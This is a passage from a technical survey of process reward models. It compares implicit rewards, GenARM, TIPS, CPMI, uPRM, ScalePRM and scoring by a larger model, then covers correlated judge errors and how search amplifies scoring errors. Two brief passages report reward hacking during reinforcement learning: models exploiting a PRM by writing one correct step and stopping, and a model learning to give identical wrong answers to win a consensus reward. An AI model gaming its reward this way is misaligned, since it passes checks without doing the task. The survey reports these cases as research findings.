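The derivation holds for any two language models. Even two models with random weights would give prefix scores that are exact soft values of a reward, though the reward would be meaningless. The derivation guarantees only that the prefix scores agree with the learned rewards of whole responses, and those rewards can be wrong. It also assumes that the reference model completes the prefix, which is not the case when the PRM guides a different base model.

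An experiment by Yuan and colleagues illustrates the gap. Rearranging the definition of the reward gives $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the trained model is itself the reward-tilted distribution for its learned reward. Sampling from it is equivalent to guiding the reference model exactly, with a weight of $1/\beta = 20$. The reference model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, solved 45.2% of MATH-500, while the trained model solved 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. Exact guidance at this strength greatly reduced accuracy, although the same rewards were useful for ranking finished solutions.

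*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can rank responses accurately without generating correct ones. The researchers trained a log-ratio reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. On new graphs, the model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but it never generated a correct route.

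The researchers also found that log-ratio rewards depend more on exact wording than rewards from a separate output layer do. The log-ratio models usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the separate-layer models did, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. These tests covered only whole responses, but prefix scores use the same token probabilities, so they probably have the same weakness.

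Yuan and colleagues argue that implicit scores should be more accurate than sampled labels because they lie between the average and the highest reward of the completions. This doesn't show that implicit scores are closer to the truth. Every soft value lies between those two, and the argument computes all three quantities from the learned reward, whereas Math-Shepherd's labels come from checked answers.

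### What the implicit scores achieved

The training set had 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, all generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models were tested with Best-of-N on MATH-500, using 4, 16 and 64 solutions from each of three models. Average accuracy was 50.4% with DPO and 48.4% with cross-entropy, against 47.8% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels for the same data. The choice of loss mattered, since KTO, another preference loss, reached only 45.7%.

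The Math-Shepherd version took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, counting both data collection and training. This figure measures computation, although the paper's abstract describes it as a saving in training data. The saving matters more than the small lead in accuracy.

Cross-entropy also works when preference pairs are scarce. With two solutions per problem, both were often right or both wrong, so DPO had few usable pairs. The cross-entropy version needs no pairs, and even with one solution per problem it improved on the single-attempt accuracy of all three models. With the full dataset, choosing solutions by its scores alone didn't beat majority voting, but using those scores to weight the vote gave the best results of any version.

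However, the output $\sigma(r)$ is not a dependable probability across problems. The score at the empty prefix is always 0, so $e^{r/\beta}$ must average 1 over the reference model's responses. These responses therefore can't all have positive rewards, even on an easy problem that the model always solves. This constraint doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd step labels. Average accuracy went from 50.4% to 50.1%, calculated from the individual results (the averages printed in that table are about a point lower). They caution that the labels were noisy and that the training method may not have been the best one. The printed loss also uses the absolute value of the step score, so if a good step had a negative score, training would push it further down. If the experiment used that formula,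 its result is weak evidence about whether step labels can help.

Scoring requires running two models, which raised the total time for Best-of-N by about 50% with a 7-billion-parameter generator and 10% with a 70-billion one. Yuan and colleagues found that they could drop the reference model without losing accuracy. Dropping it is equivalent to using a reference model that picks every token uniformly at random. The scores therefore become soft values for completions of random text, and the derivation no longer explains why the scores work.

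### GenARM: next-token rewards from preferences

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, apply a similar idea to token reweighting for dialogue. Their reward is the log-probability of the response under a separate language model $\pi_r$, with no reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The model learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. At decoding time, the next token comes from the distribution

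$$\tilde p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w}.$$

Like FaRMA, $\pi_r$ scores every possible next token in one run. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and reward model, GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.28 seconds. ARGS, with ten candidates per token, took only slightly longer, 7.74 seconds, presumably because it can process the candidates in parallel. Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidates by 20 tokens before scoring it, took 130.53 seconds. Training $\pi_r$ took 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model.

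GPT-4 compared the methods' responses to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. With ties counted as half a win, GenARM won 69.4% of comparisons with ARGS, 69.2% with Transfer-Q, 57.3% with CARDS and 51.4% with DPO fine-tuning. It therefore did about as well as fine-tuning the base model, while using nearly the same amount of computation as the guided method that needed the least.

Xu and colleagues prove that a log-probability can represent any whole-response reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but GenARM's decoding rule is still inexact. Suppose the base model and $\pi_r$ both give equal probability to the openings a and b, and to the endings c and d after a. After b, the base model gives d a probability of 0.9 and c 0.1, while $\pi_r$ gives the reverse. Tilting whole responses with $w = 1$ puts 74% of the probability on a, because the ending the base model usually writes after b has a low reward.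 GenARM picks a only half the time, since its token scores don't account for how the base model will continue.

Because $\pi_r$ is independent of the base model, a small $\pi_r$ can guide a large base model. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test, GenARM with a 7-billion-parameter $\pi_r$ and a 70-billion-parameter base model recovered more than 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning the base model with DPO. GenARM also beat Best-of-16 in direct comparisons at every model size. But against GPT-4, Best-of-16 had a higher length-adjusted win rate than GenARM, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Best-of-16's short responses.

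Developers can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and change the weight given to each at decoding time. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) replace the separate models with a single one that covers several preferences.

### Why outcome labels can leave step scores undetermined

Whole-response training constrains implicit prefix scores more than those of an ordinary reward model, because a prefix's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it. But training sees few of those responses. Suppose there are four possible responses, each with probability 0.25 under the reference model, and the training data contain only aa, labelled right, and bb, labelled wrong. Two trained models could assign these probabilities:

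| Response or prefix | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| aa (right) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ab (not in the data) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| ba (not in the data) | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| bb (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prefix a | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Prefix b | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Both models agree on the reward for aa and on the reward for bb, so their training losses are equal. But model 1 scores prefix a higher, and model 2 scores prefix b higher. More data would narrow the choice of models, but no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible long responses. The prefix scores therefore depend on how the network generalizes.

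Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point out another difficulty. The last prefix is the whole solution, so a network can fit every outcome label without learning anything about earlier steps. They observed this when they trained a PRM to predict an error probability $p_t$ after each step, with the highest one as the prediction for the solution. The PRM soon gave meaningful outputs only at the last step. Their remedy is a weighted average,

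$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}},$$

in which every step keeps some weight and suspicious steps get more. They prove that with a small enough $\alpha$, and under a mild condition on the data, minimizing the expected loss recovers the true step labels. The proof assumes that a solution's label is "wrong" exactly when it contains an error. Labels based on the final answer violate this whenever flawed reasoning reaches the right answer.

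Jia and colleagues also object that implicit rewards spread credit evenly. The loss depends on the sum of the step scores, so it pushes down the score of every step in a wrong solution equally, wherever the error is. But if a sound step also occurs in right solutions, those solutions push its score up, so the model can still learn which steps are to blame if the data contain enough of these shared steps.

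Adding some human step labels is another option. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains a PRM to predict the probability $a_t$ that step $t$ breaks valid reasoning and the probability $b_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The probability $v_t$ that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-v_{t-1})\,b_t.$$

The outcome label applies to the last $v_t$ and influences the earlier steps through this chain. The label alone can't locate an error, because a wrong answer could equally result from an uncorrected error at step 2 or at step 5. The method therefore also uses a fifth of PRM800K's human labels.

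In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared an implicit PRM, trained on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions, with a SCAN model, which learns from sampled labels. Both were built on the same 4-billion-parameter language model. The implicit PRM was almost as good as SCAN at choosing among finished solutions (68.8% against 69.2% in Best-of-8), but much worse at identifying where errors occur (an F1 of 41.5 against 61.7 on ProcessBench).

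### TIPS: step verdicts from a judge rewarded for the outcome

Fan and colleagues propose TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), which trains a language model to judge complete solutions in writing. The model reasons about a solution, marks each paragraph as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model marked the paragraphs.

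Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. If five of eight judgments reach the correct verdict, each of those five gets an advantage of $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$ and each of the other three gets −0.625. The advantage applies to every token in the judgment, including the step marks. If checking the steps carefully leads to correct verdicts more often, training makes careful checking more likely.

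The paper supports this idea with a lower bound on the information the written reasoning $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

Here $D$ is the true outcome, $R$ is the network's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts reasoning, $P_e$ is the error rate of the verdicts, and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If the outcome has 0.9 bits of uncertainty before reasoning, 10% of verdicts are wrong, which makes $H_b(P_e)$ about 0.47 bits, and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the bound is $0.9 - 0.47 - 0.1 = 0.33$ bits. The bound can't exceed one bit because the outcome is binary, but locating the first error in a 16-step solution, or finding that there is none, can take about four bits. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect some transfer from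 outcomes to steps, but it can't explain accurate error location.

In the experiments, the transfer was large. Training used only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions.

| Model | ProcessBench F1, before | After TIPS | Best-of-8, before | After TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 72.8% | 73.3% |

Even the lower ProcessBench result is 16 points above SCAN's, and it required no sampled step labels. Both models could already judge steps fairly well, though, so the outcome rewards strengthened an existing ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problem-solving left the Instruct model at 62.8 on ProcessBench, so better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain. The models improved much less at choosing solutions, with the Thinking model gaining only half a point.

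The Instruct model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before labeling, but only 0.7 points, from a start of 47.5, when it had to output labels directly. Reasoning also lengthened its average judgment from 48 tokens to 1,829. The earlier chunk-level search makes 160 scoring calls, so judgments of that length would take about 290,000 tokens to guide the generation of 3,200. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on finished solutions, which need only one judgment each, and not in guided search.

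The transfer can also fail. As training improved the outcome verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving on both. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model learned a shortcut for judging outcomes. They recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judgments get shorter, a criterion that requires no step labels. Gains were also smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 points, on tasks where language models use tools, since these tasks can fail because the model omitted an action.

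### Labels from the probability of the known answer

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label steps by how much they change the probability of the known answer $A$. Their score, CPMI, compares this change with the change for $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid x, s_i)}{p(A \mid x)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid x, s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid x)}.$$

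Suppose a step raises the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers a wrong answer's from 0.2 to 0.1. The score is $\log 3 - \log 0.5 = 1.79$. A step that only signals that an answer is coming might double both probabilities. Its score would then be 0.69 if the formula used only the right answer, but 0 if it used both. When Lee and colleagues removed the wrong answers from the formula, the resulting PRM ranked a correct step above an incorrect one only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the full formula, the figure was 77%.

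The language model only computes the probabilities of given answers, which takes far less time than writing completions. Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per problem, mostly generated by the model itself, and averaged the scores over four versions of the prompt. They labelled 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset with an 8-billion-parameter model and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on the labels. The baseline sampled eight completions per step from the same labelling model. A merged version uses completions for the first step, where CPMI is noisiest, and CPMI for the rest.

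| Labels | Labelling time | Generated tokens | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | MATH-500, Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 100% | 100% | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| CPMI | 16% | 2% | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% |
| Merged | 30% | 18% | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4% |

The evidence that CPMI saves compute is clearer than the evidence that it improves quality. With a loss that ranks steps against each other, the PRM trained on sampled labels scored 37.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 35.6 for CPMI. Lee and colleagues also chose the cutoff between right and wrong steps that gave the best F1 on each test set, so these scores are somewhat optimistic for every method.

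The labels are relative, too. Before training, Lee and colleagues subtract the median score, divide by a measure of spread and apply $\sigma$, so about half of all steps get a label above 0.5 regardless of how many are correct. The formula also conditions on the question and the current step but not on the earlier steps, which makes it hard to judge a step that only makes sense given them.

Lee and colleagues justify the CPMI score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is never negative and is just as large when a step moves the model towards a wrong answer as towards the right one, whereas CPMI scores range from about −3 to 3. The sign of a CPMI score depends on which answer is right, so the method still needs an answer key.

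## Training without human labels or verified answers

Developers who have neither human preferences nor known answers have to rely on a language model to judge partial responses. A single judgment from a model is often wrong, so the methods below are meant to improve on it. uPRM makes a model's judgments of many solutions consistent with one another, ScalePRM takes a vote among many written checks, and chunk-level guidance uses a larger model to judge the response than the one writing it.

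### uPRM: correctness marks between the steps

To train uPRM, their unsupervised PRM, Gadetsky and colleagues insert marks into solutions. They pick a candidate position for the first error, put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the step at that position, and cut off the rest. If the candidate is "no error", every step gets a plus. A language model then reads the marked text, and its next-token probabilities show how likely it finds each mark. The score of candidate position $j$ is

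$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, rescaled to add up to 1. For "no error", the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 at step 1, 0.3 at step 2 and 0.6 at step 3. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is then 0.1, at step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and at step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. The probability of "no error" is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162. These four probabilities add up to 1, and $S$ for each outcome is the logarithm of its probability, which can be computed without the model writing a critique.

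uPRM's main idea is to score several solutions together. Gadetsky and colleagues join about 13 marked solutions into one text and average their scores. Each probability now depends on the solutions and marks that come earlier in the text, which serve as examples. If two solutions contain the same algebra mistake and the first has a minus there, the model should be more inclined to expect a minus in the second. The joint score therefore favors labels that predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar principle, searching for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another.

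Labels can also predict one another without being informative. If every solution so far has a minus after its first step, the model will expect the next one to have it too. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could be high when all solutions had an error at step 1, or when none had an error, regardless of the truth. Their correction gives a solution with $T_n$ steps the weight

$$W_n = 1 + \log\sqrt{T_n + 1}$$

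and adds up the weights of the solutions labelled with either of these extremes. If the sum exceeds 75% of the total weight, they subtract the excess from the score. With twelve solutions of eight steps each, the penalty starts when more than nine have an extreme label. If all twelve do, the average score falls by 0.52.

Other limits gave similar results. However, the correction assumes that at most three quarters of a group is free of errors, and the penalty would favor incorrect labels if the true share were higher.

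### Training with an entropy term

The PRM is the same language model that computes the joint score, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a small set of trainable weights and a new output layer. It reads each solution separately and outputs the probability that each step is correct. These probabilities determine $\pi(j)$, the probability that the first error is at position $j$. Training draws a position for each solution from $\pi$, computes the joint score of the whole group, and makes high-scoring choices more likely. The full objective is to maximize

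$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(j_1, \dots, j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(\pi_n),$$

where $H(\pi_n)$ is the entropy of the PRM's distribution for solution $n$. The entropy term rewards the PRM for keeping several positions open. With $\gamma = 1$, the PRM became almost certain of its choices within 400 updates, which gave the highest joint scores but risked fitting quirks of the scoring model. With $\gamma = 9$, it stayed close to guessing evenly among positions. Gadetsky and colleagues chose $\gamma = 3$ from the training curves, so this choice needed no labels either.

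The objective also shows why joint scoring matters. If each solution had a separate score and $\gamma$ were 1, the best possible $\pi$ would equal the language model's own probabilities, which are 0.1, 0.63, 0.108 and 0.162 in the example. Training could then do little more than copy these probabilities and smooth them over similar solutions.

Training uPRM took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels with the same data and architecture. Once trained, uPRM scores solutions one at a time, so it needs no more compute than other PRMs.

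### How well uPRM finds errors and guides search

On ProcessBench, Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM with a baseline in which the same language model chose the highest-scoring position for each solution separately. The last row of the table shows the F1 that *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists for the same model as a critic.

| Use of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
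|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |

Training on the joint score clearly helped, especially on the harder problems. On Omni-MATH, uPRM found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions, up from 19%, although it accepted only 48% of correct solutions. But the untrained model did better than uPRM on all four sources when it wrote a critique. This suggests that uPRM recovers knowledge that the model already had but that the marks alone reveal poorly. Unlike a written critique, uPRM has the advantage of scoring a step without generating text.

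In Best-of-8, uPRM averaged 60.1% over three mathematics benchmarks, and nine other PRMs averaged 60.0% to 60.8%. One of the nine, which has the same architecture as uPRM but was trained on human labels, averaged 60.0%. Choosing perfectly among the eight solutions would have scored 69.1%. This test barely separates the PRMs. Math-Shepherd's PRM reached 60.4% despite its low ProcessBench score, and uPRM's accuracy on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across three runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that uPRM's scores are as good as those learned from human labels.

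With a budget of up to 256 candidates, diverse verifier tree search with uPRM beat majority voting for small generators, by 6.9 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and by 4.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With larger generators, the tree search made results worse.

When uPRM supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, two Qwen math models completed training without exploiting it, but a third model learned to exploit it by writing one correct step and then stopping. Every model exploited the PRM trained on human labels.

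### ScalePRM: sixteen checks of every solution

Rahman and colleagues use much more computation per label. Their method, which a later version of the paper calls ScalePRM, works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, checks each solution 16 times without seeing the known answer. Each check gives a reason and a verdict for every step.
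3. The majority verdict on each step becomes its label.
4. The system randomly selects one written check that agrees with the majority on every step.
5. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trains on about 63,000 of these checks. One version learns only the verdicts, and another also learns the reasons.

When a verifier's judgments of a step vary between attempts, majority voting selects the more frequent judgment, whether or not it is correct. If the verifier judges a step correctly in 70% of independent attempts, the majority of 16 judgments is right 93% of the time. If it judges the step correctly in only 30% of attempts, the majority is wrong 93% of the time.

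Rahman and colleagues compared the vote with several other labeling methods, including showing the verifier the known answer. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training labels | PRM that gives verdicts only | PRM that also gives reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, revised after self-criticism | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
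| Vote on the final verdict, then self-criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Using the known answer raised the verdict-only PRM's score by 2.5 points over a single check, and voting on every step raised it by 3.6. This is plausible, because the answer shows whether a solution failed but not where, while repeated checks reduce the noise in every step's label. Known answers may still be useful when computation is plentiful, since the paper doesn't describe voting among checks that used the answer, which could work better than either method alone. Voting's 1.1-point lead is also small, and voting on every step was the best of several methods that the team compared on ProcessBench itself.

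About three quarters of the improvement came from training on the verifier's checks at all, and the rest came from voting. As a critic, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 before training, 63.9 after learning from single checks, and 67.5 with voting. The gain from single checks may come partly from practice at the task and partly from knowledge passed on by a stronger model.

uPRM started from the same language model and reached 48.4. The training solutions were different, so the methods may not explain the whole gap, but ScalePRM also had two things uPRM lacked: a stronger judge, and written reasoning behind each label.

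### A larger model as the scorer

A stronger model can also guide the search directly, with no PRM to train. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026), a small model proposes $k$ chunks of text, usually 20 tokens long, and a larger model scores them. This chunk-level search keeps one prefix. The larger model only computes the probabilities of text that the small model has written.

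For a chunk $c$ of $L$ tokens after the text $h$, the average log-probability under a model $p$ is

$$\ell_p(c \mid h) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(c_i \mid h, c_{<i}).$$

The likelihood version of the method picks the chunk with the highest $\ell_{\text{large}}$, and the contrastive version picks the one with the highest $\ell_{\text{large}} - \ell_{\text{small}}$. Suppose chunk A averages −0.4 under the larger model and −0.3 under the small one, while chunk B averages −0.6 and −1.0. The likelihood version picks A, but the contrastive version picks B because B's difference is 0.4 and A's is −0.1. The contrastive version favors text that is more likely under the larger model than under the small one, and it was usually more accurate, by 2 to 3 points on average.

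The difference is the log-ratio used in implicit process rewards, with the larger model replacing the trained model and the small model serving as the reference. When multiplied by the chunk length, it therefore ranks candidates by an exact soft value for completions by the small model. However, the underlying reward reflects only how the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to text.

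Fixed-length chunks matter because the larger model gave longer reasoning steps higher average probabilities, plausibly because a step's first few words are the hardest to predict and count for less in a long average. Likelihood was also a poor guide to finished responses, since typical-looking text can still contain a wrong argument. When complete MATH solutions were selected by the larger Qwen model's average log-probability, accuracy fell from 55.8% with 8 candidates to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting improved from 56.6% to 63.0%.

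The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates per round. The PRM in the second row has 72 billion parameters and scores whole reasoning steps. Chegini and Feizi chose chunk lengths that gave both searches a similar number of scoring rounds. In the Qwen pair, the small model has 1.5 billion parameters and the larger one has 32 billion. In the Llama pair, they have 1 billion and 70 billion.

| Method | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MATH | Qwen: Minerva | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MATH | Llama: Minerva |
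|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, small model | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% |
| Search guided by PRM | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% | 77.3% | 46.8% | 12.5% |
| Search guided by contrastive score | 92.5% | 69.6% | 39.0% | 83.9% | 46.2% | 21.7% |
| Larger model writing alone | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 95.1% | 68.0% | 46.0% |

The contrastive score matched or beat the PRM in most of these comparisons without any reward-model training. The last row matters more to anyone who already has the larger model, because a single response from that model did better than either search.

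The larger model would also do less computation if it wrote the solutions itself. On GSM8K with eight candidates, the Qwen search produced solutions averaging 173 tokens, so the larger model read about 1,400 candidate tokens. Its own solutions averaged 164 tokens. The search may still save time, because reading many tokens in parallel can be faster than writing them one after another.

When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model guided a 7-billion-parameter one, the contrastive search averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 60.1%, the larger model alone 64.1%, and the PRM-guided search 65.2%, so the PRM contributed something that the larger model's text probabilities did not. Chegini and Feizi tested only mathematics and pairs from the same model family, so a scorer from another family might work less well.

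### What self-generated labels can teach

None of these methods checks a solution against anything outside the models, but they can make better use of information already in the models. Voting can recover a model's most frequent judgment, and training can replace a long written check with a quick score. Joint scoring can use the judgment of a clear case to help judge a less clear one.

Consistency alone doesn't determine which labels are right. If someone swapped every plus and minus in uPRM's training text, the marks could predict one another just as well. The language model gives the correct version a higher probability because it has learned what the marks usually mean and the prompt explains them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this theoretically by treating coherence, the joint probability of a model's behavior across many cases, as a form of regularization,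 with the pretrained model as the prior. More probable labels have a shorter description under that prior, so maximizing coherence means choosing the labels with the shortest description. If labels that follow a common mistake are more probable under the prior than labels that follow the correct rule, the most coherent labels will contain the mistake.

The paper also argues that the whole pipeline for such training is semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels. The methods here still depend on a good deal of human work. uPRM uses the problems and step divisions of PRM800K, and its prompt includes an instruction to treat every step after an error as incorrect. ScalePRM's prompt includes two worked examples of graded solutions. Chunk guidance needs no grading examples, but it relies on everything that went into training the larger model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond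 Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), likewise stresses that people still supply the objectives, initial data and tools when they no longer judge individual responses. It warns that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

### Detecting errors that the judges share

Agreement is evidence of correctness, but it misses many errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each financial question, for example with reworded text or reordered options. When a model's answers were highly consistent, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 33.7% when they were less consistent. But so many answers were highly consistent that this group still contained 60% of all errors. In 78% of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every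 version of the question.

Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't expose errors that the model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in all 15 further samples. A detector that measured disagreement among samples did no better than chance on many of these errors, although it caught most of the errors that varied between samples. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. These experiments tested final answers, not step labels, but a vote among 16 checks should also miss an error that the model repeats in every check.

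A second model can help detect the errors a model makes consistently, though studies disagree about how much. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added the second model's internal states to a trained detector, it found more of the consistent errors. The detector learned from answers labelled as right or wrong, so this method still requires labels.

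Other results are less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. This is consistent with the 9.6% figure, which also counts questions that the second model got right. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for anyone who wants a judge that is both strong and independent. As judges, models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

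On the financial questions, the two models shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models failed independently. Some of this excess may occur because certain questions are hard for any model. Whatever the cause, checking one model against the other can't reveal an error that both make.

Using agreement directly as a reward can increase shared errors. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the consensus of its own 16 solutions. At first, its accuracy matched that of training on known answers. After about 150 steps, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

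Formal tools can check reasoning steps without relying on a language model to judge them. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which gets its step labels from programs such as Z3 and Isabelle that verify logical and mathematical statements. This works only for reasoning that can be expressed in the tool's formal language.

For other tasks, the most dependable option is a small human-labelled sample. Zhang and colleagues recommend using one to measure how often a model is wrong when its answers agree, before relying on agreement in a new field. For ScalePRM, a developer could take 200 solutions, pick one unanimously accepted step from each, and have experts check those steps. If 5% were wrong, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points. This check would show whether the labels are good enough to train on, though it wouldn't correct them, and it would cost a tiny fraction of what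 it costs to label a whole training set.

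## How search amplifies scoring errors

A scorer whose errors are small on average can still mislead a search, since the search keeps some prefixes only because the scorer overrated them. The problem is worse for long responses because they require many scored decisions, and small errors in the same direction add up.

### The highest score is often an overestimate

Suppose every score is the prefix's true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If all the prefixes are equally good, the highest score will exceed the true value by an average of 1.0 among 4 prefixes, 1.8 among 16 and 2.3 among 64. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyzes this overestimation in beam search. Once the overestimation exceeds the gap in quality between right and wrong paths, the search tends to select wrong ones.

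Now suppose one prefix is viable (it can still lead to a right answer) and has a true value 2 points higher than that of every flawed prefix it competes with.

| Flawed competitors | Chance that at least one outscores the viable prefix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 15 | 41% |
| 63 | 62% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of chances for a large error changes.

A larger search usually also finds more viable prefixes, which can outweigh this effect. When 4 of 64 prefixes are viable, the share is the same as when 1 of 16 is, but a viable prefix gets the highest score 80% of the time instead of 59%. Large errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed, so an extremely high score is better evidence that a prefix is viable than a fairly high score is.

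Real scorers can overrate some flawed prefixes, and a larger search may then do harm. If a scorer gives a near-perfect score to 5% of flawed prefixes, a search with 15 flawed prefixes has a 54% chance of including at least one with a near-perfect score. With 60, the chance is 95%. Whether more candidates help therefore depends more on how often the scorer is badly wrong than on its average error.

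Keeping several prefixes gives some protection against scoring errors, because a beam search of width $W$ drops its one viable prefix only if at least $W$ flawed prefixes outscore it. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* ignores this protection when it calculates how wide a beam can safely be, so its result is a lower limit on the safe width, and wider beams may still help.

### Pruning is irreversible

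Beam search can't recover a prefix it has dropped. If each of 20 prunings keeps a viable prefix with probability 0.95, given that the earlier ones did, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each pruning to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A scorer that does well in tests of single decisions can therefore be too unreliable for a long search.

Even if the best response survives every pruning, the search still has to select it at the end. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes these two problems separately for one version of beam search. Its upper bound on the chance of losing the best response during pruning falls quickly as the search samples more candidates. The part of the bound that comes from the reward model's errors in the final choice doesn't fall with more samples or a wider beam.

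### Small errors accumulate in sampling

Sampling never discards a prefix just for ranking low, but it has a different problem, which Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate with the toy task described earlier. Correct responses in that task contain only a's and b's, and with exact scores the decoder picks the two letters equally often.

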